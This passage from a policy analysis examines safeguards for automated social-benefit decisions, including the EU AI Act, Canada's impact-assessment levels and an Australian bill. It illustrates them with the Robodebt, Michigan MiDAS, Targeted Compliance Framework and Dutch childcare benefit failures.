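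A fixed deadline therefore stays within the limit only if claimants with a good reason can still have the suspension fully reversed and receive the missed payments. New Zealand's rule comes closer to the bare second wording, since claimants with a good reason get more time only if they make contact before the deadline.

The NDIS method, applied as written, would give the claimant more protection. The chief executive would have to be satisfied that not replying by day 20 must always lead to suspension. No careful person could be satisfied of that, because the program cannot distinguish someone who has ignored a letter from someone who is unconscious. The instrument could let the program continue payments to people who reply, but it would have to send the other cases to officials. The danger is that the chief executive would be judging the agency's own system and, if under pressure to save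 money, might well be satisfied too easily.

This problem could arise under the same Australian reform, which allows the agency to suspend a participant's plan if the person has not answered requests for information after "reasonable attempts" at contact, and to revoke the plan if there is no contact within 90 days. The four sections now open to automation do not include suspension, but the minister could add it. A rule that counts two letters and a text message as "reasonable attempts" would be easy to program, but it may be quite unreasonable for a man in hospital who cannot get to his phone.

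### Delay and inconsistent officials

The main objection to limits of this kind is that people are slow and disagree with one another. One official accepts a broken phone as a good reason and another does not, so a claimant's income depends on who opens the file, whereas a program treats everyone alike. Section 9 of Germany's Social Code Book X also requires agencies to handle cases simply, suitably and quickly.

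Delay is a serious problem for someone waiting for a first payment. The Australian reform raised the time allowed for deciding whether a person may join the NDIS from 21 to 90 days, which may be hard on people with urgent needs. Requiring an official to approve every straightforward grant would be bad for claimants, so the exception that Brennan and colleagues make for clearly beneficial decisions is important. It is also why a limit on automating adverse decisions is easier to defend than a general preference for human decisions.

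Suspensions are different because the agency can keep paying while an official reviews the case, so the delay mainly affects the agency. Suppose it sends out 10,000 reviews and 9,000 people reply. The program can process the replies at once. If officials spend half an hour on each of the other 1,000 cases, including a phone call, the work takes one person about 67 working days, or a team of five less than three weeks. Some people will be overpaid in the meantime, and the agency should tell them that they might have to repay the money. For most of them, an overpayment is less harmful than a wrongful suspension, provided the agency does not take months to review the case.

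The charge of inconsistency is partly right, and an agency ought to address it by training staff, publishing examples of good reasons and having a second official check a sample of decisions. But the program is consistent only in a limited sense. It treats the man who had a stroke exactly like the man who took a job and ignored the letter, although their cases share only the one fact available to the program. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, quoted by Brennan and colleagues, calls discretion "a tool to avoid unfair or unjust outcomes" that a rigid rule might otherwise produce.

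The pursuit of consistency can also make a limit on automation meaningless, if an official stays involved but has little power over the result. In September 2025 the Australian government announced that it would use a tool called I-CAN in a new way of assessing what support NDIS participants need. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff would still interview each person but could no longer change the funding plan that the tool generated. An assessor who thought the result was wrong could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency's spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. The submission responds that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

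## The view that safeguards are tests and oversight of the whole system

A program can stay within every limit on what computers may decide and still make the same mistake in thousands of cases. People who hold the fourth view want someone to check the whole system for such mistakes before the agency starts using it and for as long as it runs, instead of waiting for claimants to complain.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. Correcting these decisions afterwards is slow and expensive. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the cost to taxpayers of addressing Robodebt at about $2 billion.

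Claimants are also badly placed to find this kind of error, because each sees only their own letter. A carer whose benefit is wrongly suspended can't tell whether her case is an isolated mistake or one of 10,000. The agency could find out by checking its records.

### How to look for errors in a system

An **impact assessment** comes first, ideally while the agency can still change the design. Staff record whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and how they would detect it. For an automated review of the orphan's benefit, they might check what happened to carers who did not reply last year. If a third of those suspended were eligible and had their payments restored within weeks, then even with software that works well, it is a bad plan to suspend people automatically on day 20.

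The next step is **accuracy testing**, in which the agency runs the program on cases whose correct outcome it already knows. People who understand the law have to decide those cases independently, because tests that only compare the program with its written specification will not detect mistakes in the specification.

Testers also need to choose their sample carefully, because a program can be accurate on average but often wrong about one group. If a program gets one decision in 100 wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), but it may not show which group the errors affect. Suppose software handles 400,000 medical certificates and gets 4,000 wrong, and all the errors concern 20,000 people who have recently moved house. The program is 99% accurate overall but only 80% accurate for them. A random sample of 300 would contain about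 three errors, and the testers might see no pattern. A separate sample of 300 people who had moved would contain about 60 errors.

A test also applies only to the version tested. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much home support older people receive. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office, describes it as a rules-based algorithm. According to Aged Care Guide, a website for older people and their families, the Senate heard that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The health department later cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*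 (2026). Both accounts could be true, but a trial of an earlier version is weak evidence about the version now in use.

A **public register** lists the systems an agency uses, so that outsiders know what to examine. Many Australian agencies do not provide even this. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office confirmed that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites, according to Ky Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*.

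Once the system is running, monitoring can reveal faults that the tests missed or that a change in the law has created. Useful measures include how many people soon regain suspended payments and how often reviewers change a result. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 aged care decisions and varied or set aside 132, so 59% of the decisions that reached an outcome on the merits changed. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people who seek a review are not typical.

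In an **independent audit**, people who did not build the system and do not depend on its savings examine it. In a report on the aged-care tool published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers lead to results. The department had published information about one of the algorithms on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Audits of procedure like this one can show that an agency cannot account for its system, but not how many people the system has harmed.

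These checks achieve little unless somebody has the power to stop the system. Australia's government began suspending some of its most severe automated penalties for job seekers because of faulty software and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that, more than two years later, the government planned to resume them in late October 2026. The employment department cited "necessary IT changes" and better training, but advocates objected that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The department would have answered them better by publishing a test before the restart than by describing the changes.

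If a benefit system makes payments as well as suspending them, switching it off could leave everyone without money. The agency therefore needs a plan that keeps payments going while officials take over the adverse decisions.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these tools compulsory for "high-risk" AI. Under point 5(a) of Annex III, this category includes AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, including benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The preamble mentions support for illness, unemployment and housing, among other things.

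An AI system that only performs a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, can fall outside the category. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or behaviour.

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A benefit agency that builds its own software is both. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and halt it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. This design duty does not oblige an official to examine every benefit claim.

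Article 26 sets out most of an agency's daily duties. The agency must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people that it is using high-risk AI to make, or help make, decisions about them.

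Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The assessment covers the groups likely to be affected, the harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the regulator but does not have to wait for approval.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an official makes based on an AI system's output, while the GDPR's right covers only solely automated ones. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone like CK would still rely on the GDPR.

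The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For benefit systems, the duties of both providers and deployers now start on **2 December 2027**, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation.

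It is less clear whether Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, has been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a claimant could argue that the right already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the right probably has no practical effect on benefits until December 2027.

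Systems already in use get more time to comply. The 2024 text generally exempted systems launched before the main duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. However, it required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows the cut-off for existing systems moving to the new deadline. An agency that launches a system in November 2027 may therefore have years longer than one that launches in January 2028.

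### Benefit software that may not count as AI

Much benefit software may fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines AI partly by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database, where software follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. A program that finds everyone whose medical certificate has expired and stops their payments does much the same thing, but with far more serious results.

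But the guidelines count as AI some hand-programmed software that reasons from facts and rules supplied by experts, including early programs for medical diagnosis. A large program that works out entitlement by combining hundreds of legal rules might therefore qualify, although one that only checks a date almost certainly does not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

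If ordinary benefit software falls outside the definition, an agency can automatically suspend 10,000 people's benefits without the assessment, monitoring or oversight that the Act would require for a statistical model doing the same job. The GDPR would still apply. An agency might also choose simple rules to avoid the Act, which would at least make its decisions easier to explain.

Rules are easier to audit than models, but the Act's high-risk duties would very likely not have covered Robodebt's simple calculation. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee also observed that automated decisions raise concerns including bias, error and accountability whether or not they use AI. A law about the quality of benefit decisions has little reason to exempt rule-based systems, which are the most common way of automating them.

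### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, and it expressly includes rule-based systems. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for government departments, introduced the directive in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. The directive binds federal departments, so it covers federal benefits such as Employment Insurance but not the social assistance that provinces pay.

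Before a department starts using a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. Some questions measure risk, covering how vulnerable the clients are, whether the decision involves judgement, how long its effects last and whether anyone can explain the algorithm. On other questions, the department earns credit for precautions such as consulting experts, checking the data and providing a way to challenge decisions.

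The tool expresses the risk score as a share of the maximum. Up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions has its risk score cut by 15%. The level determines many of the safeguards:

| Level | Expected effects | Notice | Explanation | Peer review | Human involvement |
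|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | General explanation of common results | None required | The computer may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Explanation of a refusal to the person concerned | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | The computer may decide |
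| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | As for level II, plus published details of how the system works | As for level II | As for level II | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As for level III | As for level II | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must make the final decision |

Departments must also test for errors and unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. A level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval.

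Suppose a federal department pays a supplement to disabled people and sends them a form each year. Its software renews payments to anyone who confirms that nothing has changed, and suspends payments to anyone who has not replied after 20 working days. The department would score points for risk because its clients are often ill and short of money, the software decides without an official and uses health data, and a suspension cuts someone's income. It would avoid other points because the rule is simple, is open to inspection and leaves no room for judgement.

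Suppose the answers come to 56% of the maximum risk score. The system is at level III, and an official must make the final decision on each suspension. The department then records that it has consulted lawyers and privacy specialists, documented its data and set up an appeals process, and so earns 85% of the points for precautions. The tool takes 15% off the risk score:

56% × 0.85 = 47.6%

The system is now at level II, and the computer may suspend people's benefits on its own. The department's precautions may be real and useful, but none of them shows why a particular recipient has not replied. A recipient in hospital has lost the safeguard most likely to help him because the department did well on the other safeguards.

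The score also depends on how the department answers questions of judgement. For example, it could call a suspension reversible because it can repay the money later, even though a recipient might lose her home in the meantime. A more cautious answer might raise the score enough to keep the system at level III even after the reduction.

The published results at least let outsiders see and challenge the answers. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, so a recipient would probably struggle to overturn a suspension solely because the department had scored its system too low.

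### Chaney's bill and the Australian government's plans

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, wants to make similar requirements legally binding. Chaney (2026) points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that Australia's compulsory policy on government AI does not cover tools without AI, and that the Ombudsman's guide to automation is voluntary. The first gap matters because a rules-based algorithm, such as the aged-care tool, can determine someone's support without counting as AI.

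Chaney's policy paper proposes safeguards for any government decision that an automated process makes or materially influences. It gives cancelling a social security payment as an example of a high-risk use. For such uses, an official would have to check the result and be able to change it, and the person affected would have a quick internal review followed by an external one. The external reviewer could make a new decision instead of only ordering the agency to run the tool again. Agencies would also publish how each system works and the results of tests before its launch, with limited exceptions to protect commercial secrets or stop people gaming the system.

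On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, based on the paper. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks its progress, lists these main requirements:

- Agencies would assess the risks before automating a significant action.
- They would notify affected people and give them a meaningful explanation.
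- Officials would be able to override high-risk automation.
- A public register would list the systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could review and audit them.
- Agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements, subject to specified exceptions.

The bill therefore combines the last three views of safeguards: rights, limits and oversight. It would regulate automation that other laws permit, without authorising any new automation. Agencies would have to comply whether or not their software used AI.

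In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP argues for checking systems in advance, writing that "governments shouldn't wait for public complaints before checking a computer's homework". She does not oppose automation in general. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that she told Parliament it can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than a person alone. She also cites a survey in which nearly 80% of respondents wanted compulsory rules, but its 761 responses came from her own electorate, so it is weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

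The bill was introduced and its second reading opened on the same day, and OPAX records no later stage. Ky Free Press reported that the government was unlikely to support it, and private members' bills seldom become law without government support. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar private proposal to require impact assessments and transparency standards (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*).

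Australia's government has accepted two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and one for a body to monitor and audit them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counted 46 instances of existing primary legislation that authorise automation, some with several safeguards and some with none.

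In its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Government response* (2026), the Australian Government says it plans legislation that would apply regardless of the technology used and contain consistent safeguards and transparency requirements. It is also considering a right to request meaningful information about how agencies make substantially automated decisions. It has not published details such as who would audit agencies and whether officials could override a result, so it is unclear whether the framework is stricter or weaker than Chaney's bill.

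Progress has been slow. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026, six ministers again committed the government to developing a framework (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). In September, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General told Ky Free Press that the department was "continuing to consult widely", and it had yet to introduce reforms. The Ombudsman's October report found that the health department had complied with neither of the Royal Commission's recommendations in running the aged-care tool.

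A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they substantially automate and the kinds of personal information they use. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) announced guidance for these organisations. These policies should help outsiders find out which agencies automate decisions, but a claimant won't learn from them why her payment stopped.

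### Who checks the agency, and who repays the claimant

The main objection to relying on tests is that agencies mostly assess themselves. The Canadian department answers its own questionnaire, and the European public body writes its own assessment of fundamental rights. Even under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk benefit system normally checks for itself whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. An agency that has promised savings has a motive to choose favourable answers, and New Zealand's ministry might have a similar motive when it reviews its own compliance.

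Supporters can reply that a published assessment is harder to falsify than a private one, and that Canada requires outside experts at level II and above. But an expert review before launch cannot show that an agency stopped monitoring the system a year later. This is why Chaney's paper calls independent oversight one of the most important requirements and says the oversight body must have enough money and power. Without access to the program and a sample of real cases, even a well-funded auditor might learn only whether the agency had completed its paperwork.

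The other objection is that a claimant gains nothing from an audit. If she loses her housing benefit in March and an auditor finds the fault in November, the finding does not get her the money she missed. Article 86 of the AI Act would give her an explanation, and another article would let her complain to the regulator, but the Act gives her no right to have the benefit restored.

Supporters of this view reply that audits should supplement appeals, not replace them, because audits can find errors affecting people who never complain. If only 200 of 10,000 wrongly suspended people complain, an audit could identify the other 9,800. Appeals can't prevent wrongful suspensions, but good tests before launch could have prevented all 10,000.

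This reply holds only if the agency corrects past decisions as well as the program. The AI Act requires providers to take corrective action on a faulty system, and Canada's directive requires departments to monitor for unintended outcomes. Neither expressly requires an agency to reopen decisions the system has already made. Whether the 9,800 people get their money back would depend on the law governing the benefit, and perhaps on whether they learn of the fault.

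## Which safeguards would have stopped known failures

In four well-known schemes, two in Australia, one in Michigan and one in the Netherlands, agencies wrongly took money from people on benefits. Some safeguards would have stopped wrong decisions before they took effect. Others would have revealed the fault while the scheme was running, or only got people their money back. These judgements are estimates, because nobody can rerun the schemes under better rules. They also come from failures that somebody exposed, so they are weak evidence about safeguards that prevent failures without anyone noticing.

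### Robodebt

Australia's working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often knows only what they earned over a longer period. From July 2016 the benefit agency, Centrelink, filled this gap by using the person's average income. Carney (2018), in *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, points out that an average doesn't show how much the income varied.

Suppose Maria earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, $26,000 in all, and claimed no benefit. She then lost her job and received a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting that she had no income. Her former employer wrongly told the tax office that she had worked there all year. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

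| For each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $450 × 13 = $5,850 |

Maria owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of $5,850, most of the $7,150 she received. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year but the wrong one for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

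Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 7% of them, using legal powers to get payslips from employers or statements from banks if necessary. Under Robodebt, the agency stopped using those powers and left people to disprove their alleged debts. It expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, up from 20,000 a year. The government hoped to recover $2.1 billion over four years.

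Maria had several formal protections. Carney notes that the data-matching law required written notice and 28 days to respond. She could also send in her payslips, ask for a reconsideration and appeal to a tribunal. But some debts were up to seven years old, and until late 2016 Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Carney expected the most vulnerable people to assume that the agency was right and try to pay.

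These rights helped some of the people who used them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report included one debt that fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once the agency had better information, and another that fell from $3,777.43 to zero. But correcting individual debts did not change how the agency calculated them. Carney also sat on the tribunal, and in 2017 he set aside several debts because an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Centrelink did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the agency could comply with each ruling and keep using averages for everyone else.

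Carney argued that an agency claiming a debt has to establish that the debt exists, and that a person's failure to disprove it is not evidence. The government conceded much the same point in November 2019, in the court order mentioned earlier, which concerned a single debt. In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, put the unlawful claims at $1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this. It refunded the money, cancelled the unpaid debts and paid a further $112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

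A legal check before launch did not stop Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. The scheme lacked someone outside the project who would see the advice and had the power to stop the launch. An accuracy test would also have exposed the fault. Testers could have taken 300 people with irregular earnings, calculated their debts from real payslips and compared the results with the program's.

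In recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain in plain language on their websites how they used automation and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Access for experts could have exposed Robodebt early, because a welfare lawyer who saw an annual income divided by 26 would have known that the law required fortnightly figures. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, unfairness, bias and difficulty of use.

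The government accepted both recommendations, and the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* promised money to develop the framework. By late 2026 the government had delivered neither the framework nor the new auditing arrangements. BTW Media reports that an official update in March 2026 listed work on both as ongoing.

A bill from Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, would amend four welfare and student assistance laws in response to some of the Commission's other recommendations. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) lists no progress since the bill was introduced on 25 August 2025.

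### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and look for fraud. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight. The agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession pushed state unemployment above 15%, according to STPP (2024), a public policy programme at the University of Michigan.

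MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. If the reports differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. It also sometimes spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, which is essentially the mistake Robodebt made.

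Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a fraud finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds, or up to $8,000 from someone accused of fraudulently claiming $2,000.

Many people missed the deadline because they had not seen the accusation. The agency sent many of its questionnaires and findings to claimants' online accounts, which people had little reason to open after they found work and stopped claiming, and it sent letters to old addresses. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to give people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). The auditor also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's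 alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

Several figures for the system's error rate are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | 8% upheld |
| 22,427 fully automated findings, in the state's first review (December 2016) | 93% wrong |
| 40,195 fully automated findings, in its completed review (August 2017) | 85% wrong |
| 22,589 findings with some human involvement, in the completed review | 44% wrong |

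The completed review is the best guide to the error rate because it covered the most cases. It implies that about 44,000 of nearly 63,000 fraud findings were wrong. The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the first review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explained that this review covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Open Minds calculated an error rate of 92% from appeals, but people who appeal are not typical of everyone accused.

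The last two rows show that the error rate was about half as high when staff took part. This does not prove that staff caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random. MiDAS may have decided cases alone mainly when nobody replied, and those findings were especially likely to be wrong. Even if staff caused the whole difference, they still took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud.

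An audit in January 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticise the agency, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and, FOX 17 reported, promised to have employees double-check the system's results. By then claimants and journalists had publicised the false accusations, and a lawsuit soon followed. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to review every case and reimburse people.

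In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in September 2015. It had taken his tax refunds over a finding of fraud that it later withdrew. An appeal court held that they had sued too late because the time limit ran from the notices of fraud. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it ran from the date the agency took the money. Under the appeal court's rule, people could have lost the right to sue by missing a message in an account they no longer used.

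In July 2022 the same court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution's guarantee of fair procedure. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, on top of about $21 million it had already refunded. STPP calculates that people waited nearly nine years for the settlement.

A test before launch would very likely have stopped MiDAS. At an error rate of 85%, a sample of 300 fraud findings would have contained about 255 mistakes. A limit on what computers may decide would also have helped, because fraud depends on what a person intended. In the submission on Australian disability insurance described earlier, Brennan and colleagues would generally bar automated decisions about states of mind. That rule would have ruled out MiDAS's automated fraud findings, although the agency could still have asked staff to approve them.

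### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian job seekers must, for example, attend appointments and apply for jobs in return for their benefit. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so. Most job seekers deal with private companies called employment service providers, which record "demerits" against them. After several demerits, a job seeker enters a penalty zone. The first failure there costs a week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the benefit stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

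Before April 2022, the law required the benefit to stop after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even if the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon might not deserve to lose a month's income.

The software did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official at Services Australia would decide whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

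An official therefore took part in each of these cases and followed the procedure, but answered only one of the two questions in the law. An agency might still describe that as meaningful human involvement, and then rights that cover only fully automated decisions, such as those in Britain's Article 22C, would not apply.

The 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of them were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, compared with 16% of everyone using the service over roughly the same period. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

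The mistake began while officials were drafting the amendment. The employment department believed the new wording would only support what it was already doing. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied it did not expect any processes to change, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

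Parliament had also ordered a safeguard in the 2022 Act, which required the head of the department to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but delayed it to wait for the government's wider plans on automation after the Robodebt report. The Ombudsman thought a framework that later needed changing would have been much better than none.

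The department tested the software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had compared the software with the law. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions without legal support, but even repeated checks were unlikely to find these cancellations because the agency believed the automation was lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department had draft legal advice by March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had chosen to put the risk on job seekers instead of bearing it itself. Another 45 people lost their benefit after the pause, under a related section that the department did not suspend until September.

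In March 2025 the department paused several more penalties because of failures that, according to a press release on Medianet, affected more than 10,000 people. Three months later the consultancy Deloitte finished reviewing the whole computer system. Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and warned that current practices risked producing unlawful ones.

By 1 December 2025 the agencies had repaid $872,963.80 to 604 of the 964 people, an average of about $1,445. The department offered compensation only if it thought an official who considered the case properly would have let the payment continue. Anyone it turned down could send more information about events up to three years old. People who had borrowed money or paid penalties on missed bills had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because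 it made job seekers do the work of correcting the agencies' error.

On 26 October 2026 the department resumed some of the penalties, according to its website (DEWR). It again cancels payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to, and suspends payments to people who refuse suitable work. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, points out that the cancellations affected more than 80,000 payments in the year before the pause. The Digital Protections Framework is still a draft, more than four years after Parliament required it.

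The cancellations that the Ombudsman investigated remain on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan (2026), expects them to resume in early 2027, once people are involved at the key points. Officials will have to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness (DEWR).

This could work well, but the officials will need better information than they had before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' records about job seekers were often minimal and generic. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of officials' decisions that someone could not meet the requirements were based on information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome therefore often depended on whether job seekers were willing and able to explain their circumstances to an official they had never met.

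A better safeguard might be to compare the software with the law whenever the law changes. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, now encourages something similar. In its March 2026 guidance, it asks departments that propose laws on administrative decisions to consider how computers will be used to make them. Considering this seriously in 2021 would probably have prevented all 985 cancellations.

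### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials took part throughout, which makes the case a good test of the claim that human involvement is enough.

Dutch parents can get an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and checks the details later. For years, it demanded the whole year's allowance back if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share.

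Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. They can prove that they paid only €1,500 of their share. A proportionate rule would give them the allowance on the €11,500 they can prove:

€10,000 × 11,500 ÷ 12,000 = €9,583

They would then owe €417. Under the tax authority's rule they owed €10,000, about 24 times as much.

Fraud teams made matters worse by treating families as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. In 2014 officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The tax authority also used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials did not know why the model had selected a file, so they could not tell whether the suspicion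 had any basis.

Officials sent the demands, considered the objections and defended the decisions in court. Parents could appeal, but this was of little use while the judges agreed with the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate approach.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. Parents, their lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for answers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned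 the following month. It had promised at least €30,000 to each parent who had suffered serious harm. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 victims, although many waited years for full compensation.

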